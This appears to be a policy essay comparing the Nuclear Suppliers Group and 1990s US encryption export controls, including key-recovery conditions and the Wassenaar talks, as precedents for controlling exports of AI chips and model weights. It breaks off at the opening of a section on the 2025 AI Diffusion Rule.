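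The IAEA's main tool is safeguards, the inspections, seals, cameras and bookkeeping it uses to check whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. In the 1950s and 1960s, buyers could often avoid them. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) uses archives in several countries to trace how India did so.

Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied that they had reached a deal in Moscow. They invited the Soviet leaders to India that November, and afterwards told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. India used similar tactics with Western suppliers. After France offered to build a reactor, India said that two other governments, which it did not name, were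 likely to help. British officials worried about coming third behind the French and the Americans, and in 1955 Britain handed over the designs for India's first research reactor on better terms than the French had offered.

India refused IAEA safeguards on the facilities it imported, and it dealt with each supplier separately. Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and an American firm helped design a reprocessing plant. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974.

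Canada and the United States had obtained promises that India would use the CIRUS reactor for peaceful purposes. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and the suppliers had no agreed definition of peaceful use to contradict this. American officials had a similar problem in Yemen, where they lacked an agreed definition of "misuse".

### What members of the Group promise

Seven nuclear suppliers began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already committed members without nuclear weapons to renounce them in return for help with civilian nuclear power, but France and India had not signed it. According to Gheorghe, France and West Germany did not want to join the new group and agreed only under pressure from Washington and Moscow.

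The members adopted guidelines in January 1976 and made them public in 1978. A government that receives an export application first checks the trigger list, which covers reactors, fuel, heavy water and the equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Exporting anything on the list triggers the need for safeguards. The buyer's government must then promise not to use the item for any nuclear explosive, an end-use condition that closed the gap India had used. It must also protect the item physically, which is a security condition, and obtain consent before passing it on. Unlike most arms exporters, the Group also requires checks by an outside inspector. The guidelines ask members to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in practice members have hardly ever sold it to a country that did not already have it.

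The Group has no treaty and no inspectors, and each member applies the guidelines through its own licensing law. Exemptions and changes to the rules require consensus, so Gheorghe's description of a cartel in which a single member's objection stops a transfer is accurate for those decisions. For an ordinary sale, the exporting government decides alone, and the others can only complain.

Until 1992 the guidelines required safeguards only on the exported item and on what it produced. A buyer could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and make plutonium in another building it had built itself. In 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which meant that a buyer without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The new rule would not have revealed Iraq's programme, because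 Iraq already had a full-scope agreement and had hidden the work from inspectors. The members also added controls on dual-use goods such as special steels and machine tools, which addressed Iraq's methods more directly.

### Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Romania

Suppliers were still competing hard while the Group was forming. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The deal put IAEA safeguards on the plants. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but it could not match the German offer because Washington would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology and in 1974 had stopped guaranteeing fuel for new foreign reactors.

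Washington failed to get the deal cancelled, but West Germany announced in 1977 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. Brazil got much less than it had ordered. Only one of the eight reactors was running by the early 2000s, and the German enrichment process never worked commercially. The safeguards on the German plants remained in force, but Brazil did its sensitive work in a navy programme that developed its own centrifuges outside safeguards.

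France had offered reprocessing plants to both Pakistan and South Korea. The South Korean sale is better documented, and it shows how much pressure the United States needed to apply to stop a single sale. President Park Chung-hee wanted at least the option of a bomb after the Nixon administration began reducing the American military presence in Asia. His government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for the reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

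The Ford administration first tried an inducement, a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. Seoul welcomed the idea, hoping to use it to play the suppliers off against each other. Washington then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it was compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors if Seoul kept the French contract. The United States also threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. In January 1976 Seoul began to back down.

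Gheorghe treats this as a success for the Group, which adopted its guidelines that same month. But American pressure and a payment to France seem to have been the main causes, and South Korea depended on the United States for its defence. Few buyers are that dependent. Pakistan was less so, and its French contract lasted until 1978, when France abandoned it after two years of American pressure. By then the French contractor had reportedly delivered most of the blueprints. Pakistan meanwhile built enrichment plants from centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and it eventually made its weapons with uranium.

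Suppliers competed for Romania's business both before and after the Group formed. In the late 1960s Canada offered it such generous terms for power reactors that the head of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. It negotiated with an American firm, then bought from a French one in 1978 at a much better price and with less intrusive inspections. The United States and France both belonged to the Group by then, which shows that members can adopt the same conditions and still compete on how strictly they check them.

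But Romania bought no more nuclear technology from the West after that, because its leaders feared that suppliers would insist on inspecting everything. Its scientists extracted a little plutonium in the hot cells in 1985, but turning the laboratory into a full-scale plant would have required foreign help, which Romania could not get by the 1990s.

### Tarapur

The fuel supply for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, is a rare example of what happens when one supplier raises its conditions and others do not. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for the station for 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel there and accepted safeguards on the station.

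Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. After a two-year grace period, it barred nuclear exports, including those under existing contracts, to any country without nuclear weapons that refused full-scope safeguards. India refused, arguing that Washington could not rewrite an agreement fifteen years after signing it. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter allowed further fuel exports to Tarapur over the objections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Senate let the decision stand by 48 votes to 46, but later shipments were clearly at risk.

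In reply, Indian officials suggested that if the United States broke its promise to supply the fuel, India need not keep its own promises about safeguards or about the plutonium in the fuel it had already used. Washington therefore had an interest in helping India find another supplier. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel and the safeguards would continue.

France adopted the full-scope requirement itself in the early 1990s and stopped supplying fuel. China, which was not yet a member of the Group, sent fuel in 1995. Russia, which was a member, sent fuel in 2001 under an exception for safety emergencies that most other members thought did not apply. India could have tried to end inspections at Tarapur when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, but it made a new agreement with the IAEA instead.

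India therefore complied with the condition that successive suppliers demanded and avoided the extra one that only the United States and a few others insisted on for most of the 1980s. Changing supplier was not especially hard, since French fuel could be made to fit American reactors. The two conditions also differed greatly in what India would have had to give up. Inspections at Tarapur did not threaten its weapons work, which used plutonium from CIRUS and other reactors, but inspections at all of India's nuclear sites would have ended that work.

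India's experience after 1992 weakens the case for shared conditions. Nearly all suppliers then demanded full-scope safeguards, and India still refused them. By 2007 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. India could endure the shortage because it had learned to build reactors itself, so its best alternative to imports was a smaller domestic programme with no foreign conditions. An agreement among suppliers makes it harder to buy elsewhere, but it has much less effect on a buyer that can make the product itself.

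### India's exemption and Pakistan's reactors

In September 2008 the Group exempted India from the full-scope rule. The Bush administration had lobbied for the exemption as part of a wider partnership with India, though several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, were reluctant. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It also promised to keep its moratorium on testing and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology.

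Supporters could say that the exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection than sixteen years of refusal had. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that India would get the benefits promised to the treaty's signatories without having signed it. Both points are fair. The exemption also did little for the United States, which had worked hardest for it. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in September 2008, days before the United States did, and India's strict liability law of 2010 then discouraged American reactor makers.

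China's sales to Pakistan weakened the same rule, though the Group had granted no exemption for them. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and has not accepted full-scope safeguards, so members should not sell it reactors. China joined the Group in 2004, having already built one reactor at Chashma and contracted for another. It later agreed to build two more there, saying its earlier commitments to Pakistan covered them. Other members doubted this but could not stop the sale. China then built two larger reactors near Karachi.

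All these reactors are under IAEA safeguards. In Pakistan, as in India, the minimum safeguards requirement has in effect fallen back to what it was before 1992, with inspectors at the imported reactor but not at the weapons plants. Gheorghe reports that the members could not agree whether to admit either country. The United States and Russia supported India, while China favoured Pakistan and opposed India.

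### Did the Group slow the spread of the bomb?

Gheorghe argues more broadly that suppliers want market share and, without common rules, relax their conditions for fear that a rival will offer a looser contract. They do this even when the buyer does not openly play them off against each other. Great powers have the strongest reasons to prevent this, but they have to cooperate to do it. Cooperation should be easiest when there is only one great power and hardest when several compete intensely.

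To test this, Gheorghe compiled a chronology of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, identifying the supplier of each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. The periods compare as follows:

| Period | Great-power relations | New nuclear-armed states | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two powers, intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two powers, milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
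| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | 1 | 0.4 |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total did not grow. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975, and the remaining sales came with strict safeguards. In the late 1970s, twelve countries were seeking a bomb or the ability to build one quickly. By 2014, Gheorghe counted only Saudi Arabia.

Ten nuclear-armed states are a small sample, and the early figure includes the United States, which had no market to buy from. The countries that most wanted the bomb, and were most able to build it, would probably have built it first under any export rules. The figures for plant sales are better evidence because they measure what the Group tried to change.

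Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, finds Gheorghe's theory persuasive but offers two simpler explanations for the decline. Treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew steadily stronger over the same decades, whatever the balance of power. Suppliers also learned from experience, above all from India's test, which technologies were dangerous to share. If so, they may never be as willing to sell enrichment plants as they were in the 1950s, even if great-power rivalry intensifies again. Early suggests that a sharp rise in such sales over the next 10 to 20 years would favour Gheorghe's theory over the simpler explanations.

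The few countries that got round the Group did so through a supplier outside it. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. Gheorghe sees this as a sign of how well the Group worked, since buyers could get the technology nowhere else and few others dared to try. It also shows that one determined outsider can be enough for buyers to get round the Group. In the later book *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe warns that the conditions that helped early buyers are returning as power spreads among more countries.

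### The UAE accepts

A country that wants to buy American reactors or major components needs a "123 agreement", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires it. In its agreement, which came into force in December 2009, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Officials came to call this promise the gold standard. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not require buyers to make it.

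The UAE had alternatives to American suppliers. France had signed its own nuclear cooperation agreement with the country in 2008, and a French consortium bid to build its reactors. Days after the American agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean group led by the state power company, KEPCO, over the French and American bidders, for about $20 billion. The Korean reactor descended from an American design and used American components, so the UAE still needed Washington's agreement, and the American condition applied even though the American bidder had lost.

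The UAE also gave up little by making this promise. Its government had already announced in 2008 that it did not intend to enrich or reprocess, partly to reassure other countries about its plans. A country with four reactors can buy fuel abroad much more cheaply than it can make it. The F-35 terms it later rejected would probably have required it to give up far more.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the UAE's agreement allows it to seek revision if a neighbour gets easier terms from the United States. A concession to Saudi Arabia could therefore weaken the UAE's existing promise not to enrich uranium. Gheorghe reports that the UAE had already declared in 2015 that it no longer felt bound by the promise, after an international deal let Iran continue to enrich.

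### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia wanted the right to enrich uranium, which the UAE had given up. It based its case on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not forbid enrichment, and on its rivalry with Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. For Riyadh, accepting the American condition meant giving up an option it might one day want for its defence.

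It also knew that Washington had not asked this of every country. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Vietnam's agreement took effect in 2014 without the gold standard, while talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled because American negotiators insisted on it in the Middle East. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Washington has since become open to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea as well.

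Riyadh had several other possible suppliers. It bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015, and Gheorghe describes interest from France, South Korea, China, Russia and the United States in its much larger plans for power stations. Some of these suppliers depended more on Washington than others. South Korea would probably need American consent to export its reactor, as it did for the UAE. Russia has a long record as an exporter. The Stimson Center's *Disruption and the Nuclear Industry* counts 42 reactors of Russian or Soviet design operating in 11 other countries in 2023. But under the build-own-operate contracts that Russia introduced in 2010, it controls a plant from construction through fuelling to decommissioning, so the buyer gets little sensitive technology.

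China was the most likely source of looser terms. Gheorghe noted in 2019 that China had not said whether it would demand anything like the gold standard. He predicted that if the United States or Russia imposed strict terms, Riyadh could turn to China to pressure them into relaxing those terms. Brennan (2025) similarly argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that as the United States loses its dominance in nuclear exports, it also loses the ability to influence other countries' rules on proliferation and safety.

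The United States held talks with Saudi Arabia during Donald Trump's first presidency and Joe Biden's (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). In July 2026 the two countries' energy ministers signed a cooperation agreement and a separate agreement on safeguards (World Nuclear News, *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*, 2026). *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute, 2026) sets out the main terms, which differ from the UAE's in two important ways.

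| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Renounced | Possible, depending on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense |
| Wider IAEA inspections (the Additional Protocol) | Accepted | Not required; a bilateral safeguards agreement takes their place |

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access so it can look for activities a country has not declared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* notes that 144 states have signed it and asks why Saudi Arabia should be different. The bilateral substitute for the Protocol covers only facilities under the American agreement. Other Saudi facilities would remain under the kingdom's ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which is less effective at detecting undeclared activities.

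The study leaves Washington some leverage, because it postpones the decision on enrichment. The Carnegie Endowment expects that any cooperation on enrichment would take long negotiations and bring further restrictions. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, by the American advocacy group J Street, also describes the study as a way of postponing the issue. By the time it ends, Saudi Arabia may have committed itself to American reactors. If so, the cost of switching suppliers will strengthen Washington's position, but American companies will also have contracts to lose.

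Trump made a further demand after the signing, saying the agreement would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords and so recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait, confident that the administration would give in rather than miss its chance with a friendly Congress. AGSI reports that the administration submitted the agreement as originally drafted, while White House officials still insisted the demand stood. Saudi officials avoided arguing about it.

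Congress had 90 days to review the agreement, and House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a similar resolution, with three Republicans joining the Democrats. That left the 30-year agreement on course to take effect on 14 December (Inquisitr, *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49*, 2026). A successful resolution would still have had to survive a presidential veto. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and the sponsors said they would return to the issue when the new Congress meets (Zengerle, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). AGSI expects the Democrats could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

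Competition from China and Russia surely helped Riyadh, but it may not fully explain why the gold standard failed there. The kingdom waited for years without buying a power reactor from any of the other bidders, which suggests that it valued American cooperation highly. The administration also wanted the sales for American companies and closer ties with the kingdom. And accepting the standard was far harder for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE, so the kingdom might have refused even if no other country had offered it a reactor.

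### A suppliers' group for AI

Several proposals would apply the nuclear model to AI. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would develop safeguards and monitor compliance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one of the precedents it lists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something closer to a suppliers' group, in which a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set technical thresholds for controlled chips, classify buyers, decide how many chips each class could receive, and update the rules as chips improve.

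Chips suit this approach fairly well. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the United States and its allies already coordinate controls on some of the machines and software that chip factories need. A chip can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors could count chips roughly as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. No such inspectors exist yet, whereas the IAEA was already 18 years old when the nuclear suppliers met in London. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do either. Without inspection, members of an AI group could all promise the same conditions and then compete by not checking whether buyers met them, as France did to some extent in Romania.

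Model weights would be much harder to control than chips. Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for material. If a plant received 100 kilograms and can show only 95, inspectors ask where the rest went. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have no shortfall to find. Suppliers could agree to conditions on hosted access, or not to publish certain weights, but they could not recall a model after one developer had released it. An agreement on weights would therefore have to include every developer capable of making a comparable model, while an agreement on chips could still work if a few small suppliers stayed out.

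A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs, like AI model weights, were information that no supplier could take back. But Pakistan still had to buy special steel and electrical equipment abroad, and exporters later tightened controls on such goods. Weights also need chips to run, but the comparison is only partial because many buyers already own enough chips to run a finished model.

The other serious objection is that Chinese suppliers may not join, and Chinese laboratories already publish capable open-weight models. Gheorghe's theory gives some reason for pessimism, because China and the United States are intense rivals and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has become harder to run. China also sold reactors to Pakistan despite being a member of the Group. But the Soviet Union helped found the Group in the middle of the Cold War, and it and the United States kept cooperating there through later crises.

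Whether China would join in conditions on AI exports depends largely on their purpose. Moscow could accept the nuclear guidelines because they restricted third countries, and neither superpower wanted more nuclear-armed states. American chip controls largely restrict China itself. They resemble the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which Western governments used to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc and which no one expected Moscow to join. China might consider shared conditions against uses that would also threaten it, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on banks and power grids, but it has no reason to help enforce an end-use condition that keeps American chips out of Chinese hands.

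## Encryption software in the 1990s

Nobody can count copies of a program the way nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies. The United States still tried to control exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages and files so that only someone with the right key can read them. For most of the 1990s, companies could export it freely only if they weakened it. From 1996 the government offered looser limits to companies that promised to build in a second way to decrypt data, for the authorities to use. No earlier case comes closer to a government attaching a technical condition to exported software. By January 2000 the government had dropped both requirements for most customers.

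### Key length and key recovery

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. If the cipher has no other weakness, finding a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as finding a 40-bit key. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed nearly 5,500 years to find a 56-bit key, though an intelligence agency with special-purpose machines could work far faster. No one could find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility.

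Key recovery leaves the cipher strong, but the manufacturer or another approved company stores a copy of the key or some other means of unscrambling the data. Officials with legal authority can use it "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user", according to *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS). Some businesses wanted spare keys in case an employee lost one, but they objected to a government role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

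Key recovery resembles a safety condition on an AI model, since it mostly benefits people other than the buyer.

### The 1996 offer

Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence for each customer and could wait months to get one. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and the software firm RSA Data Security on quicker approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

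The limit also weakened the software that Americans used. No law restricted encryption within the United States, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and many companies did not want to pay for a separate domestic version. Diffie and Landau conclude that the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad.

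The US government had already tried to promote key recovery directly. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, and planned to keep a copy of every chip's key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports a 1994 poll that found 80% of Americans opposed it. That year Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

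Under a policy the Clinton administration adopted in October 1996, a company could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if it filed a plan to build or market key recovery. Control over commercial encryption exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of that year. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration renewed a company's permission every six months if the company had met the milestones in its plan.

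| From | Exports on easier terms | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Up to 40 bits, with approved ciphers | Pass a review |
| January 1997 | Up to 56 bits | File a key-recovery plan and meet its milestones |
| January 1997 | Any length, with key recovery built in | Name an acceptable holder for the spare keys |
| End of 1998 | Up to 56 bits | Pass a one-time review |
| January 2000 | Any length, to non-government users | Pass a one-time review and report some sales |

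The offer lasted less than two years. In September 1998, three months before the offer was due to expire, the administration stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit exports. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers had come to expect 128-bit keys, and a strong cipher costs no more to build or run than a weak one.

The condition also hurt products that did not contain it. An advisory committee to the President reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security firms often told customers in their countries that all American encryption had a back door. In the bargaining model, buyers' distrust of the supplier narrowed the capability gap even where the software had not changed.

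### Why the President set aside foreign availability

Unlike the State Department's munitions rules, the Commerce Department's rules took account of whether buyers could get the same thing abroad, so moving encryption to Commerce would have let exporters invoke this foreign availability test. President Bill Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), better known as Executive Order 13026, prevented this. Its stated reasons were that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that the government could not argue about foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products but did not have to act on them.

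An intelligence agency scanning millions of messages must decide within a fraction of a second which to record. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would interfere with that choice if enough people used it. A German program that a few careful customers sought out would therefore hinder the NSA less than encryption in every copy of an American browser. So the existence of an equivalent product abroad does not prove that an export is harmless.

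The second reason is harder to accept because it left the government as the only judge of its own claim. It also let officials avoid saying how good the foreign products were.

### 805 foreign products

Researchers at George Washington University and NAI Labs, the research arm of the software company Network Associates, surveyed encryption products made outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 in a December 1997 survey. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

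At least 167 of the 805 products, about one in five, used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The most common was Triple DES, which applies that standard three times and was used in at least 123 products.

The team started with a database that two members' laboratory had kept since 1993. To update it, they posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists, went through trade magazines and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. The update took three weeks, so it probably missed some products. The researchers judged that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average, based on products the laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

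The administration disputed this picture in *Encryption*, a chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 report to Congress. The chapter accepted the earlier count of 656 foreign products but pointed to 963 American ones. It argued that American encryption was better overall and that the United States still dominated the world software market. Product counts cannot settle the dispute, because they treat a program with ten users the same as one with ten million.

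But the bureau conceded that customers chose by price, features and advertised strength, and that few, if any, tested a cipher before buying. If so, buyers would choose a 128-bit foreign product over a 40-bit American one even if the foreign one was badly made. In their advertising, the Estonian firm Cybernetica promised long keys and no back doors, and the British firm JCP described American export versions as "crippled".

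Some buyers could get strong encryption without giving up American software. The German firm Brokat, founded in 1994, sold software that added 128-bit encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to the President's advisory committee. Because a bank's customers could keep Netscape or Internet Explorer and avoid the American limit with an add-on, the difficulty of switching products did little to protect American leverage. In May 1997 the US government had already begun to let banks give their customers home-banking software with keys of any length.

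Most buyers nevertheless stayed. In fiscal 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration approved licences worth about $2 billion and refused only 13 applications, according to its 1999 report. Its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) lists approvals worth $3.7 billion and 20 refusals for fiscal 1999. Both years' figures leave out products that companies weakened in advance or never tried to export.

### The attempt at Wassenaar

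American export limits would have cost American firms less if other exporting countries had applied them too. The United States spent two years seeking this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose rules exempted mass-market encryption software of any key length. In December 1998, the 33 members agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits and to lift controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits.

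Both sides claimed success. The American announcement, in the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), described the change as closing "a significant loophole". The German economics ministry stressed that the United States had failed to win special treatment for key-recovery products, in a press release translated in Kuner (1998), *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*. The ministry added that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it, and that public-domain software stayed exempt.

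The members had agreed on a limit but not on the condition Washington cared about most. Each also kept its own licensing system and could decide how strictly to apply the limit. Even that agreement did not last. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying to help its companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption controls among its members and close partners. Washington matched the change within weeks.

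### What the government kept

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, allowed exports of encryption products with any key length to companies and individuals almost everywhere. An exporter submitted the product for a technical review and could ship after 30 days unless the bureau objected. Retail products could also go to governments. Anyone could publish open-source encryption code by sending the bureau a copy or its web address.

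Sales of other products to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did services that telephone companies provided specifically to governments. Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because the government kept control over exports for the national communications systems that American intelligence agencies most wanted to read. The government gave up its influence over the design of ordinary software but continued to learn what companies were exporting.

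### Why the controls gave way

Public opposition at home explains much of why the key-recovery requirement fell first. Americans could already use any encryption they liked, and few chose the government's version. In 1997 a group of almost a dozen specialists, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that key-recovery systems were inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use. A bank that bought encryption to keep outsiders out had little reason to pay for a second way in. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also declined to endorse key recovery in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it later that year. This opposition does not explain why the key-length limit fell a year after the recovery requirement, since that limit gave no one a spare key.

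Industry lobbying is the best explanation for the end of the limit. In 1999 the SAFE bill, which would have removed most encryption controls, gained 258 co-sponsors in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That was well over half of the House, but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto. Five committees approved versions of the bill, two of which were much stricter than the original. In September the administration announced that it would loosen the controls itself, which Diffie and Landau interpret as a way to avoid a law that would have taken the decision out of its hands. They also note that Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for President and needed support in Silicon Valley.

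Foreign products mattered mainly because they gave the lobby its argument. American companies still dominated the market, but they could point to Brokat and warn that others would follow. Hoffman presented the university's survey to Congress in June 1999, three months before the announcement, and the university's later summary describes it as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. The survey could not have started the campaign, since members of Congress had been introducing such bills since 1996. An exporting government can evidently become unwilling to impose a condition while most customers are still buying from its country's companies.

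Free publication made the export controls partly unenforceable. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called PGP with keys far longer than the export limit, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government took no action. The export rules covered code on a disk but not the same code on paper. Still, most people used whatever encryption came with their software, so the controls on Microsoft and Netscape remained effective long after PGP had spread abroad. The open-source provision of January 2000 looks like a direct concession to the difficulty of controlling freely published code.

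Court cases put pressure on the same part of the policy. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, argued that needing a licence to publish his encryption code violated his right to free speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one, but withdrew its opinion in September to rehear the case. Other judges disagreed. Phil Karn, an engineer, had told a court in Washington that the ciphers on his disk were already available abroad, and the judge replied that this was a matter of foreign policy for the President. A third plaintiff, the law professor Peter Junger, won a favourable ruling only in April 2000, after the liberalisation. The risk of losing in the Supreme Court gave officials a reason to relax controls on published source code, but much less reason to relax them on the finished products that Microsoft sold, which made up most of the trade.

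### What carries over to AI models

An AI model, like encryption software, is a file that anyone holding it can copy. Commentators were comparing the two before the June 2026 controls on two Claude models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) likens those controls to the encryption controls. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned in 2024 that controls on AI models could revive the dispute over free speech. The free-speech argument may be weaker for model weights, because cryptographers read each other's source code to learn how a method works, whereas a person can learn very little by reading billions of numerical weights.

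The political lesson probably does apply to AI. Like the software companies in the 1990s, American AI companies compete abroad and can tell Congress about each sale they lose to a foreign rival.

The clearest difference between encryption software and AI is the cost of training a model. One person could write PGP, and Swiss researchers designed a 128-bit cipher that at least 54 of the foreign products in the 1999 survey used. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. In 2024 BIS proposed that developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and expected this to affect only a few firms. With so few suppliers, governments could agree on shared minimum conditions more easily than they could for encryption. But the cost of training protects a supplier only while its model's weights stay secret.

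Encryption with a 128-bit key was also strong enough for almost any customer, so a foreign firm that offered it had caught up for good. AI models are still improving, and a supplier that loses its lead can regain it with the next release. Its leverage may therefore rise and fall, whereas the encryption exporters' leverage only declined.

Hosted access makes an even larger difference. Encryption ran on the customer's own computer, where the supplier could not observe it, and key recovery was an attempt to regain that visibility. A company that hosts an AI model can already see how customers use it, and can change the terms for one country without shipping a second version of the product. A misuse filter rarely affects most customers, because they never ask for what it blocks. It hinders security researchers more, because their legitimate requests can look like an attack, and they are the customers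 most likely to look for a model without the filter.

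## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also created the first American export control on the weights of AI models. Most countries could still buy a limited number of chips, and data-centre operators could buy many more if they accepted security and end-use conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

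### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two reasons for requiring licences worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries to which exports needed no licence. BIS also expected developers to train the most advanced models on increasingly large clusters of chips, and it wanted those clusters to stay in countries where theft and diversion were unlikely.

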